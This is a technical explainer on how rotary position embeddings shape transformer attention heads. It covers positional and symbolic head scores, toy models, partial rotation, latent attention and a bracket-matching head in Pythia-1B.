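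Researchers disagree about what the slow planes are for. Hong and colleagues argue that slow planes are better at distinguishing distances, because the fast ones turn too irregularly over long stretches of text. Barbero and colleagues argue that slow planes are useful because distance hardly affects them. Each argument fits some planes. At base 10,000, plane 49 of 64 makes a full turn in about 6,300 tokens, so it can separate near from far within Llama 2's context of 4,096 tokens. The slowest plane turns by less than half a radian over the same context, so distance hardly affects it. The results on fixed-offset heads show that fast planes encode the positions of nearby tokens very well.

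A check by Hong and colleagues supports the view that distance matters little in the slow planes. When they removed the rotation, the relation between distance and dominant dimension hardly changed within the original context, so the relation probably comes from the queries and keys themselves. These can differ with distance because a head looks for different kinds of token nearby and far away. Beyond the original context, the dominant dimension jumped suddenly in the unmodified model but not when the rotation was removed.

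*Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting accounts by measuring how effectively a model uses each rotary frequency. It tests Llama 4, which has both RoPE and NoPE layers. A periodic pattern appears only in the RoPE layers, which is better evidence that rotation causes it than a comparison between separate models such as Llama 2 and GPT-2. The pattern occurs across the whole range of frequencies, which counts against a strict division into fast planes for position and slow planes for content.

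The same paper reports that weakening the dimensions with extreme entropy made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy on downstream tasks and slightly improved next-token prediction on average. It suggests that such dimensions are often redundant. This does not necessarily contradict the collapse that Jin and colleagues saw, because they replaced the largest entry in every query and key, and those entries may not be in the dimensions with extreme entropy. A dimension that is redundant for the model's accuracy may also matter to a particular head, because other heads can make up for the loss. In Gemma's first layer alone, for example, six heads give at least 10% of their attention to the previous token.

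## Testing a head by moving tokens

The lengths of a head's queries and keys show which rotary planes could affect its attention. To find out whether the head attends by content or by position, an analyst can move tokens around and see whether the attention moves with them. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn this idea into a definition, a theorem and a pair of scores. (The ICLR conference published the paper in 2026 under a shorter title, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*.)

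### A grid of tokens and positions

Fix the query at position $n$, and let $a_{k,j}$ be the score that token $k$ would get if its vector were at position $j$. These scores form a grid with one row per token and one column per position. The model computes only the diagonal entries $a_{j,j}$, where each token is at its own position.

A head acts positionally on an input if every column of the grid is constant, so that a position gets the same score whichever token is there. It acts symbolically, as a content-based head, if every row is constant, so that a token gets the same score at every position.

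A NoPE head acts symbolically on every input because its score does not depend on position. A RoPE head acts positionally on any input where all the keys are the same, and in a grouped model this applies to every head in the group.

A head can also be neither. In the earlier example of a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, the scores of tokens X and Y trade places between one token back and three:

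| | One token back | Three tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Y | −0.42 | 1.00 |

Neither the rows nor the columns are constant. This head responds to combinations of a token and a place.

### The exclusion theorem

If all rows and all columns are constant, the whole grid is constant, and the head attends equally to everything. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version of this for heads that are only approximately positional or symbolic. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in score when another token takes over a position, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the average squared change when a token moves to another position:

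$$D_{\text{pos}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{j,k}\,(a_{k,j} - a_{j,j})^2, \qquad D_{\text{sym}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{j,k}\,(a_{k,j} - a_{k,k})^2$$

The theorem bounds the variance of the actual scores $a_{j,j}$ above by $D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$. The paper writes both quantities as sums over all $(n-1)!$ permutations of the tokens, but its proof reduces them to these averages over pairs.

The proof takes two positions $j$ and $k$ at random and goes from $a_{j,j}$ to $a_{k,k}$ in two steps. Putting token $k$ at position $j$ changes the score to $a_{k,j}$, and then moving the token to position $k$ changes it to $a_{k,k}$. The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so the average squared difference between $a_{j,j}$ and $a_{k,k}$ is at most $2(D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}})$. The variance is half of that average, so it is at most $D_{\text{pos}} +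 D_{\text{sym}}$.

For example, if both averages are 0.01, the standard deviation of the scores is at most 0.14. A token one standard deviation above the mean then gets only about 15% more attention than a token at the mean. A head that picks out particular tokens therefore can't be close to both kinds of behaviour.

The converse is false. In the example above, if X stands one token back and Y three tokens back, both actual scores are 1.00 and the attention is uniform, yet the head is neither positional nor symbolic.

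### From the definition to a score

No trained head meets these definitions exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close each one comes:

1. Divide the text into $m$ blocks, such as one sentence each. Take the attention from the last token and average it over each block, which gives $d_1, \dots, d_m$.
2. Exchange blocks $i$ and $j$, and measure the average attention at the same two places again, $d'_i$ and $d'_j$. If the blocks differ in length, move the boundaries to fit.
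3. Compare the pair $(d'_i, d'_j)$ with the original pair $(d_i, d_j)$ by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. This is the positional score for the swap. The symbolic score compares $(d'_i, d'_j)$ with the reversed pair $(d_j, d_i)$.
4. Average each score over many swaps, giving more weight to swaps between blocks with very different attention. The weights are a softmax of $|d_i - d_j|/\tau$, where the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the largest differences dominate.

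Suppose a head gives block 3 an average attention of 0.030 and block 7 an average of 0.010. After the swap, the place of block 3 gets 0.012 and the place of block 7 gets 0.028. The scores are

$$\text{positional} = \frac{0.012 \times 0.030 + 0.028 \times 0.010}{0.0305 \times 0.0316} = 0.66$$

$$\text{symbolic} = \frac{0.012 \times 0.010 + 0.028 \times 0.030}{0.0305 \times 0.0316} = 1.00$$

The attention has followed the blocks almost perfectly, yet the positional score is still 0.66. Other outcomes show how to read the numbers:

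| Attention before | Attention after | Positional | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.030, 0.010) | (0.030, 0.010) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| (0.030, 0.010) | (0.010, 0.030) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| (0.030, 0.010) | (0.020, 0.020) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (0.030, 0.010) | (0.003, 0.001) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| (0.039, 0.001) | (0.001, 0.039) | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A perfectly symbolic head gets a positional score of 0.60 if it gives one block three times as much attention as the other, and 0.05 if it gives it 39 times as much. The score therefore depends on how concentrated the head's attention is as well as on what kind of head it is.

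The two scores also always add up to at least 1. For one swap, their sum is

$$\frac{(d_i + d_j)(d'_i + d'_j)}{\sqrt{d_i^2 + d_j^2}\,\sqrt{d_i'^2 + d_j'^2}}$$

and a sum of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of the sum of their squares. So no head can score low on both, even if it responds only to combinations of token and place. The head with tokens X and Y gets the maximum on both scores, because the swap lowers both tokens' scores from 1.00 to −0.42 and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

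Cosine similarity also ignores the total amount of attention, as the fourth row shows. If a head gives 99% of its attention to an attention sink at the start of the prompt, its scores reflect how it distributes the remaining 1%. An analyst should check how much attention the blocks get before labeling a head.

Because the query stays in place during every swap, this test can't distinguish a head that attends to the 50th token from one that attends 100 tokens back if both rules pick out the same token.

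### Swapping text or swapping vectors

The definitions and the notation for the scores describe permuting the vectors that enter a head, but the experiment, as described, appears to swap text in the prompt. According to the appendix, Urrutia and colleagues generate alternative inputs by exchanging the blocks of text, so the model processes each edited prompt from the beginning.

The two procedures are equivalent in the first layer, where a token's vector depends only on the token, but in later layers they can give opposite results. Suppose an early head marks each item's vector with its place in a list, and a later head attends to the vector marked "third". If we exchange the third and eighth items in the prompt, the early head marks the item moved into third place as "third", so the later head still attends to the third place and its positional score is high. If we instead exchange the two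 vectors just before the later head reads them, the mark moves to the eighth place, the later head attends there, and its symbolic score is high.

There is good evidence that models write such marks. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and finds three kinds of signal in the tokens of each pair, one of which is positional. Activation patching can separate them with inputs on which each signal points to a different answer. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* studied a line-wrapping task in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found that position information in the hidden states usually peaks in the middle layers. Song and Zhong found only a small positional component in Llama 2, but this is consistent with the other results because their averages over texts miss a token's place in a list or a line.

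When tokens are swapped in the prompt, a head in a middle layer can get a high positional score without using the rotation itself. Even a NoPE head could do so by matching positional information that earlier layers added to the vectors. The exclusion theorem doesn't strictly apply, since it assumes fixed vectors, and editing the prompt can change every vector after the edit, including the query. Because a prompt swap tests the model up to and including that head, testing the head alone requires replacing a key while holding its position fixed.

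### Scores in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Urrutia and colleagues' main test uses Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 26 layers of eight heads each. The prompt lists 256 people and their favourite colours, one per line ("Alice likes the color Red"), followed by a question about one person's colour. It ends just before the answer, so the last token's attention should help find the colour. Each line is a block. The swaps use nine evenly spaced lines, with one question about each.

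Heads tend to get high positional scores in early layers and high symbolic scores in late layers. The two scores are negatively correlated across heads, which Urrutia and colleagues see as strong support for the exclusion theorem. But much of this correlation comes from the scoring formula. If a head attends to only one block of a swapped pair, both before and after the swap, its two scores add up to 1, so when one score is high the other must be low. The difference between early and late layers is more informative because it does not follow from the formula.

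The label also depends on which line of the list the question is about. For the first line, most heads are more symbolic than positional. This balance gradually reverses as the line gets closer to the end of the list, although the model and the list stay the same. A claim such as "Head 3 of layer 10 is positional" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

Four smaller sets of plots cover instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5 and 1.5 billion). In all four, symbolic behaviour again predominates when the question asks about the first line. The 2026 follow-up paper describes the change from positional early layers to symbolic late ones as common to many real models. All these results come from one kind of prompt, a list of names and colours.

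Urrutia and colleagues connect behaviour with frequency by treating each rotary plane as a small head. They apply the softmax to that plane's contributions alone and compute its positional and symbolic scores. The symbolic score is high for slow planes, the positional score for moderately fast planes, and both for the fastest planes. They report this pattern across heads and layers, extending what Barbero and colleagues saw in a few heads of Gemma 7B.

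Part of the pattern follows from the rotation, because the slowest planes hardly rotate across the list's roughly 1,500 tokens, and an unrotated head is symbolic by definition. The result for moderately fast planes is more informative about training, since these planes rotate many times across the list and could respond to any mixture of token and place. Their high positional scores suggest that their keys hardly differ from one line to the next.

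High values on both scores in the fastest planes do not show that attention is uniform from token to token, though Urrutia and colleagues attribute them to uniform attention, as the theorem suggests. A line such as "Alice likes the color Red" takes about six tokens, roughly one full turn of the fastest plane. Averaging over a line would therefore cancel most of that plane's effect, leaving the block averages nearly uniform even if the plane strongly favoured particular tokens within the line.

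Most of the plots cover single planes, but a whole head can combine several behaviours. The first head of layer 12, for example, scores fairly high on both measures, so calling it just positional or just symbolic would be incomplete. Most of its key length is in the slowest planes, where it acts symbolically, but a broad middle range, where it acts positionally, also contributes.

### One-head models on three tasks

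To test whether frequency limits what a head can do, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with a single layer, a single head and a single rotary plane. Each model had a fixed rotation frequency, so the experiment could compare frequencies directly. They used three tasks:

| Task | Example | Answer | Frequency that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | B D A C, then 2 | A (counting from zero) | Fast enough to separate neighbouring places |
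| Retrieval | A4 B7 C2, then B | B7 | Zero or very low |
| Partial induction | A4 B7 A9, then A | A9, the latest match | No single frequency, but zero combined with a low one |

A symbolic head cannot solve the index task. Swapping two letters moves their scores with them, so the model gives the same output even though the right answer has changed. A positional head fails at retrieval because its attention stays in place when the answer moves. The retrieval proof assumes that the model outputs the token with the most attention. A sufficiently flexible MLP after the head can overcome the limit, though Urrutia and colleagues' example of this is artificial.

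A single plane is enough for the index task. As in the worked previous-token head, every token has the same key, but the query's angle now depends on the number in the question. The score at position $i$ is $\cos(\theta(j-i))$, which is highest at the requested position $j$. The frequency $\theta$ must be below $2\pi/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, or the score can peak at more than one position. For retrieval, each letter can have its own direction in an unrotated plane, which lets the head match the query to the key.

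Partial induction needs both an unrotated plane, which matches the letter, and a slow plane, which adds $\cos(\theta_2\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the offset, to score the more recent match higher. With 16 letters spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring letters are 0.39 radians apart. In a text of 33 tokens, the slow plane must turn by less than about 0.012 radians per token, or a nearby wrong letter could outscore a distant right one. A plane this slow gives recent tokens only a very small advantage. The scores of matches one and two tokens back differ by only 0.0002, so the head needs a scaling factor of about 22,000 to give the nearer one 99 times the weight.

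The models were trained on sequences of 32 tokens plus the question, with a vocabulary of 16 letters and 32 numbers. The ten frequencies tested ranged from no rotation to one full turn over the sequence, or about 0.19 radians per token. Models with low frequencies did well at retrieval and failed at the index task, while higher frequencies reversed this pattern. No single-plane model succeeded at partial induction, and accuracy fell as the frequency rose. Adding an unrotated plane solved the task as long as the other plane rotated slowly enough. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between scores and frequencies, because the researchers set the frequency themselves. They apply to heads with one or two planes, while a head in a real model has many more.

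The effect of a wrong frequency also depends on where the answer is in the sequence. When the frequency is too low for the index task, accuracy is lowest in the middle, because a token there has neighbours with similar scores on both sides, while a token at either end has them on only one. For example, if the plane makes half a turn over 32 tokens and the scores have no extra scaling, the requested token gets 6.5% of the attention at either end and 4.3% in the middle. When the frequency is too high for the retrieval task, accuracy is highest in the middle.

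Urrutia and colleagues compare the index result to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to miss information in the middle of long prompts. The resemblance suggests that the same mechanism may cause both, but the researchers did not test this in full-size models.

After training on the index task, the keys lined up in one direction and the queries spread out by requested position, as in the theoretical construction. The first head of layer 12 in Gemma looks similar in one of the planes where it acts positionally.

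### Following a chain through twelve layers

A single head can make only one lookup. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) study how heads divide a task that needs several lookups. They trained one transformer on chains of numbers and another on chains of letters. Both use RoPE and have 12 layers with one head per layer.

In the number task, each number gives the distance to jump back, and the chain ends at a letter. In the sequence p q r s 3 1 2, the final 2 leads two places back to the 3, which leads three places back to q. In the letter task, the second letter of a pair is the first letter of the next pair in the chain. In a4 b7 cb dc, the final dc leads to cb, which leads to b7. Each training sequence had 17 tokens and needed between one and four jumps.

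Untrained heads scored high on both measures because their attention was nearly uniform. During training, heads became "pure", with one score high and the other low. Each model reached its best accuracy only once the relevant heads were pure. Since a low score requires concentrated attention, this partly means the heads had to start selecting tokens. The experiment does not show that purity causes the improvement, and it covers only one training run per task.

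The number model needed both positional and symbolic heads. It learned sequences with one jump first, then those with two, three and four, as more positional heads appeared. The letter model used only symbolic heads and learned all chain lengths at nearly the same time, when the last of these heads emerged in the final layer.

Urrutia and colleagues then traced attention on correctly solved examples and found three operations:

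- **Index:** a number attends back by its own value and copies the token there if it is a letter.
- **Retrieval:** a pair attends to the earlier pair that begins with its second letter and copies it.
- **Reflexive:** a position keeps what it already has, which carries the answer through the remaining layers.

The number model processes all positions at the same time, so it resolves a chain starting from the letter. In p q r s 3 1 2, the 3 copies q in one layer. The final 2 already attends to the 3's position in that layer, but that position doesn't hold a letter yet. In the next layer, the 2 copies q from there.

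The scores alone would not show this. In one four-jump example, the last token attends to the right place in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), but no information moves until layer 3. A positional score describes where a head attends, but the head may still contribute nothing to the answer. The reflexive operation is similarly ambiguous because either a positional or a symbolic head could perform it, though the trained models used symbolic ones.

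The frequencies that the layers use fit this account. In the number model, the first four layers use planes that turn by 0.87 to 1.00 radians per token on average, and the last seven use planes that turn by about 0.005. Four fast layers are just enough for the longest chains. In the letter model, the average is 0.087 in the first layer and about 0.01 or less in the rest. Each figure is the frequency at a layer's weighted average plane number, so the layer may also use planes far from that average.

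### Longer inputs

The construction for the index operation separates the right position from wrong ones less clearly on longer inputs. Its plane turns by a fixed angle per token, and among $n+1$ angles on a circle, two must lie within $2\pi/n$ of each other. Some wrong position therefore scores almost as high as the right one. Urrutia and colleagues call the gap between the two highest scores the discrepancy and prove that it is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ for this operation.

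For retrieval, the corresponding bound is $1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$, where $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring letters. With no rotation it does not shrink at all. The table uses the frequency of the letter model's third layer (0.0027) and its eight letters:

| Input length | Index gap, at most | Retrieval gap, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.13 |
| 290 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |

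To test the trained models, Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant tokens at the start of the sequence. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, about 50 times its training length, while the number model barely worked on longer sequences. The answer stayed as close to the end as before, so the test measures resistance to distraction, not retrieval over long distances.

The theory correctly predicts which model does better, but not by how much. It predicts that the retrieval gap will vanish at about 290 tokens, where the rotation equals the angle between two neighbouring letters, but the letter model still works at 850 tokens. The letter model has 64 planes per head, and a wrong letter that lines up in one plane may not line up in the others. Extra planes also helped the previous-token head, so the single-plane bound for the index operation does not limit full-size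 heads.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-jump versions of both tasks to three commercial models with reasoning switched off. The table shows accuracy in percent, with length measured in items before the question:

| Length | GPT 5.4, number / letter | GPT 5.5, number / letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number / letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 / 96 | 55 / 87 | 40 / 92 |
| 32 | 45 / 99 | 23 / 96 | 15 / 88 |
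| 100 | 8 / 85 | 7 / 66 | 6 / 86 |
| 300 | 6 / 40 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 80 |

Accuracy on the number task soon falls close to the 4% expected from guessing one of 26 letters. Accuracy on the letter task falls much less, though GPT 5.4 drops to 40% at the greatest length. The comparison somewhat favours the letter task, because the researchers kept only models that scored at least 85% on it at length 16 and set no such condition for the number task. Counting back 100 items may also be harder than finding a matching letter for reasons unrelated to rotary planes. The results fit the account of positional and symbolic heads, but they do not show that such heads produced them, because nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' attention.

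## Separating content from position when only part of a head rotates

When a head rotates every coordinate, content and position multiply inside each rotary plane, and an analyst can separate them only approximately. Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated. Each attention score in these models is exactly the sum of a rotated term, which depends on the offset between the query and key positions, and an unrotated term, which does not. An analyst can therefore compute the attention that each term would produce alone.

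### An exact split of the score

Write $q^U$ and $k^U$ for the unrotated coordinates of a query and key. The score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big[ \underbrace{\sum_{m} A_m \cos(\theta_m \Delta + \varphi_m)}_{\text{rotated}} + \underbrace{(q_i^U)^\top k_j^U}_{\text{unrotated}} \Big]$$

where $m$ runs over the rotated planes only. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, describe partial rotation as RoPE with some frequencies set to zero, and NoPE as RoPE with all of them set to zero.

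The QK circuit splits in the same way:

$$W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = (W_Q^R)^\top R_\Delta^\top W_K^R + (W_Q^U)^\top W_K^U$$

Here $W_Q^R$ and $W_K^R$ are the rows of the query and key matrices that produce rotated coordinates, and $W_Q^U$ and $W_K^U$ are the other rows. The unrotated term has the same matrix at every offset, so the methods that Elhage and colleagues developed for unrotated heads apply to it without correction. An analyst can measure the whole unrotated block's contribution, but, as in GPT-2, a single coordinate in it has no meaning by itself.

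The split applies to scores, not to attention. The softmax exponentiates the total, so a token's weight is proportional to the product of a rotated factor and an unrotated factor. Suppose a query can attend to three tokens, with these scores after scaling:

| Token | Unrotated score | Rotated score | Attention, unrotated only | Attention, rotated only | Attention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
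| A | 4 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

The head gives 79% of its attention to B, although neither sum alone ranks B first. The attention patterns from each sum alone are useful diagnostics, but the model never computes them, and averaging them doesn't give the head's real pattern.

### Partial rotation

Developers disagree about how much of a head to rotate. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, list the choices in several well-known models:

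| Share of each head rotated | Models |
|---|---|
| 25% | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Qwen3-Next |
| 40% | Phi-2 |
| 50% | Nemotron-4-340B, GLM-4.5 |
| 100% | Llama models, most Qwen models |

Khan and colleagues found only one earlier discussion of what share of a head to rotate, in the GPT-NeoX paper, which recommended 25% and influenced several later models. From the public logs, they infer that this recommendation was based on a model of 124 million parameters trained on 82 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

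Models that rotate the same share of a head's coordinates can still rotate them at different frequencies. Pythia spreads its rotated planes over the usual range, from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001. Barbero and colleagues' p-RoPE variant keeps the fastest planes of the standard schedule and leaves the slowest unrotated. In a 256-dimensional head with a quarter of its coordinates rotated, the slowest rotated plane takes about 47,000 tokens for a full turn in Pythia's scheme and 58 in p-RoPE. Slow planes suit content because distance hardly affects them, so the rotated sum in Pythia can carry content as well as position. In p-RoPE at this share, the rotated sum has no slow planes for matching content over long distances.

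### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), the design in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, gives position its own coordinates. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, set out its equations. For each token, the layer computes a compressed vector $c_j$, normalises it, and stores it together with one rotated key $k_j^R$. All heads share both. Head $h$ obtains its own unrotated key, $W_{UK}^{(h)} c_j$, and its own value, $W_{UV}^{(h)} c_j$, from the compressed vector. The score is

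$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{(q_i^{U,(h)})^\top W_{UK}^{(h)} c_j + (q_i^{R,(h)})^\top R_\Delta^\top k_j^R}{\sqrt{d_U + d_R}}$$

with $q^R$ and $k^R$ taken before rotation. With DeepSeek V3's proportions and 128 unrotated coordinates per head ($d_U$), there are 64 rotated ones ($d_R$) and 512 numbers in the compressed vector. The cache then holds 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 16,384 for 64 ordinary heads of 128 dimensions.

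In the rotated part of an MLA layer, all heads share one key, as in multi-query attention. If the compression discards a direction of the residual stream, no head in the layer can match on it through the unrotated key or copy it through the values. A separate matrix computes the rotated key directly from the residual stream, so that key may still respond to the discarded direction.

The keys an analyst records also depend on the inference code. Efficient code multiplies each head's query by $W_{UK}^{(h)}$ in advance and compares the result directly with $c_j$, so the analyst will find one 576-dimensional key per token. If the code expands the keys instead, each token has a separate 192-dimensional key for each head. The scores are the same in both cases.

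Liu, Peng and colleagues calculate that, with random starting weights, the entries of the rotated key have $d/d_c$ times the variance of those of the unrotated keys, where $d$ is the width of the stream and $d_c$ is the length of the compressed vector. For a stream of width 7,168 and a compressed vector of length 512, the ratio is 14. They add a scaling factor to remove this imbalance, but acknowledge that training can break the assumptions behind the calculation. In a model without the correction, long rotated keys may reflect the starting imbalance, so their length alone is weak evidence that a head relies on position.

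### Layers without rotation

Other models apply RoPE in some layers and not in others, as Muse Spark Open does with its short-range and global layers. Khan and colleagues cite Cohere and Meta models that also leave RoPE out of selected layers. In a layer without RoPE (a NoPE layer), the whole score is the unrotated sum, and each head has a single QK circuit. This makes the head's matrices easier to interpret, though its inputs may still carry position information from earlier layers.

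### A bracket-matching head in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) apply the split to a head in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads. They gave the model strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with up to four types of bracket. A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket still open, called the matching opener here. Pythia-1B learned this from ordinary pre-training alone, and it predicts the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time.

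L14H1 (layer 14, head 1, counting from zero) is one of several heads that the researchers identify as reading the type of the matching opener. Its queries and keys have 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. For 256 strings, the researchers recomputed the attention from each set of coordinates and checked how often the matching opener received the most attention. The averages give equal weight to each distance bin between 2 and 24 tokens.

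| Coordinates used | Matching opener receives the most attention |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| 192 unrotated | 15.27% |
| 64 rotated | 0.041% |

The complete head gives the opener its highest attention in fewer than one case in five, and the unrotated coordinates alone reach 87% of that success rate. L14H1 contributes to finding the opener but doesn't find it reliably.

The result for the rotated coordinates is far below chance. The test used windows of 80 tokens, so choosing a token at random would succeed at least 1.25% of the time. The rotated coordinates must therefore systematically give higher scores to other tokens. For example, they might give the highest score to the previous token, which is never the matching opener because the opener is always an even number of brackets before the position that predicts its partner.

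These percentages do not measure how much the rotated sum contributes to the complete head. Adding it to the unrotated sum raises the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but this is a net figure because the rotated sum may correct some errors while causing others. As with token B in the worked example, the rotated sum can also determine which token the complete head ranks first, even when the rotated sum alone does not rank that token first.

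They also do not show that the head finds the opener by content alone. Of Pythia-1B's 32 rotated planes, 12 turn by less than 0.1 radians over 24 tokens, so they could match content almost as well as unrotated coordinates. The low score shows only that the rotated coordinates together do not find the opener. The unrotated coordinates could also use positional information from earlier layers. On strings with four bracket types, Ji and colleagues' linear probe of the stream at layer 2 explained 59% of the variance in distance to the most recent open bracket. This information is therefore available, but the probe does not show whether L14H1 uses it.

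### Replacing the key at the same position

A second experiment tests directly whether the content of the key matters. Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching opener with the key of a different type of opening bracket from another string. Both keys came from the same position, so the rotation did not change. Across 6,212 pairs of queries and replacement keys, mean attention to the matching opener fell 65.5%, from 0.1833 to 0.0632.

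Replacing the opener's key leaves all the other scores unchanged, so the ratio of attention on the opener to attention on everything else is multiplied by $e^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the change in the opener's score. If every pair behaved like the average, the score would fall by about 1.2.

The key swap shows that attention depends on the key's content even when the token's position is fixed. Recomputing attention from separate coordinates could not establish this. But the description of the experiment does not specify whether the swap replaced the rotated coordinates, the unrotated ones, or both. If it replaced the whole key, part of the drop in attention could come from content in the slow rotated planes. The recomputation fills this gap by showing which coordinates are enough to find the opener. Replacing only the unrotated coordinates, and then only the rotated ones, would test in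 one experiment both whether attention depends on the key's content and which coordinates matter.

Bracket type may also not be the only cause of the drop. A key from another string can differ in nesting depth and in anything else that earlier layers wrote about the preceding brackets. Swapping in keys with the same bracket type at the same position would show how much these other differences matter, but the researchers report only swaps with a different type. About a third of the attention remains after the swap. This could come from position or from what all opening brackets have in common, since the replacement key still belongs to an opening bracket at the same position.

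To test whether L14H1's output affects the prediction, Ji and colleagues removed from it the three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from 61.4%. As a control, they removed random directions from all 15 components that write evidence about the closing bracket, which changed accuracy by at most one point. They acknowledge that the study covers one model and one synthetic task.

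### Whether models benefit from unrotated coordinates

If heads need both to use position and to match content at any distance, models that apply RoPE to only some coordinates should do better than models that apply it to all or none. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training versions of Gemma 2B from scratch on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following examples. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

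| Position encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Full RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Full RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| p-RoPE, fastest 75% kept | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| p-RoPE, fastest 25% kept | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Fastest 25% removed instead | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Ordinary partial rotation, 75% | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |

The version that keeps the fastest 75% of planes has the lowest perplexity on both datasets, as Barbero and colleagues predicted. But its perplexity is only 0.5% lower than full RoPE's on Wikipedia and 0.01% lower on FlanV2, and they report one figure per design and dataset, with no measure of variation between runs. NoPE is about 9% worse than full RoPE on Wikipedia, so the benefit of rotating some coordinates is much clearer than the benefit of leaving some unrotated. The Wikipedia results also don't strongly support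 removing slow planes in particular, because removing the fastest quarter did slightly better than full RoPE too.

The 8,192-token context also makes this a weak test of the main theoretical advantage of unrotated coordinates, their ability to match content at any distance. In a 256-dimensional head at base 10,000, the slowest plane turns by only 0.9 radians over that length. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger benefit at longer contexts but lacked the resources to test it.

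Khan and colleagues trained models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Rotating 10% or more of each head gave nearly the same final loss as full RoPE, but did not improve on it. Rotating one plane per head, or none, gave a higher loss. At a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, the 10% model did slightly worse than those with more rotation, but better than those with one plane or none.

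In the 64-dimensional heads of the 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model, 10% is about three planes. This is consistent with the worked example of a previous-token head, where using a single plane put much of the attention on a wrong offset and adding planes corrected the error. But Khan and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so the loss curves do not show that this is the reason.

Their result seems to conflict with the poor performance of p-RoPE at 25%, but the choice of frequencies may explain the difference. Keeping only the fastest quarter of the frequencies leaves no plane that can separate near tokens from distant ones, whereas Pythia-style partial rotation keeps some slow planes at any reasonable share of rotated dimensions. Neither group tested both schemes at the same low share.

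### Different rotations for different heads

Wang and colleagues argue that heads with different jobs need different frequencies. They trained a one-head model to detect whether a marked token was within a particular window of positions. The model used only a narrow band of frequencies, which moved lower as the window widened. Their method, AdaRoPE, therefore lets each head learn its own frequencies and how strongly to scale its scores as the text grows. In grouped models, all heads that share a KV head use the same learned frequencies, but each has its own scaling.

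They compared it with other encodings in four types of model trained on educational web text. The table shows average training loss over the last 200 steps:

| Model | NoPE | Full RoPE | Partial RoPE | AdaRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style, 430 million parameters | 2.740 | 2.692 | 2.686 | 2.663 |
| Llama-style, 1.3 billion | 2.491 | 2.452 | 2.444 | 2.442 |
| OLMoE, 2.7 billion | 2.798 | 2.725 | 2.718 | 2.717 |
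| Qwen3 with gated attention, 430 million | 2.724 | 2.671 | 2.659 | 2.656 |

Partial RoPE had a lower loss than full RoPE in all four models, which is better evidence for leaving some coordinates unrotated than a difference in a single model would be. But the differences were only 0.006 to 0.012, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose in two models and fell in the other two. AdaRoPE had the lowest loss and the highest average accuracy in all four models, but in three of them its loss was at most 0.003 below that of partial RoPE.

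AdaRoPE also changes the scaling, so its advantage over RoPE doesn't by itself show that heads need different rotations. In an ablation on the smaller Llama-style model, making all heads share one learned set of frequencies raised the loss from 2.663 to 2.685 and lowered average accuracy from 51.23% to 50.90%. Removing the learned scaling had a similar effect, with a loss of 2.683 and accuracy of 50.77%. The first result supports separate frequencies, but only in one small model.

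AdaRoPE stores the logarithm of each frequency, so a learned frequency can approach zero but never reach it. As a result, no part of the score is exactly independent of the offset, as it is with partial rotation. Analysts also have to look up the frequencies of each head, or of each group in a grouped model, before comparing profiles. Deeper layers learned lower frequencies on average, so planes with the same number can rotate quickly in one layer and slowly in another.

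## Classifying heads from their weights alone

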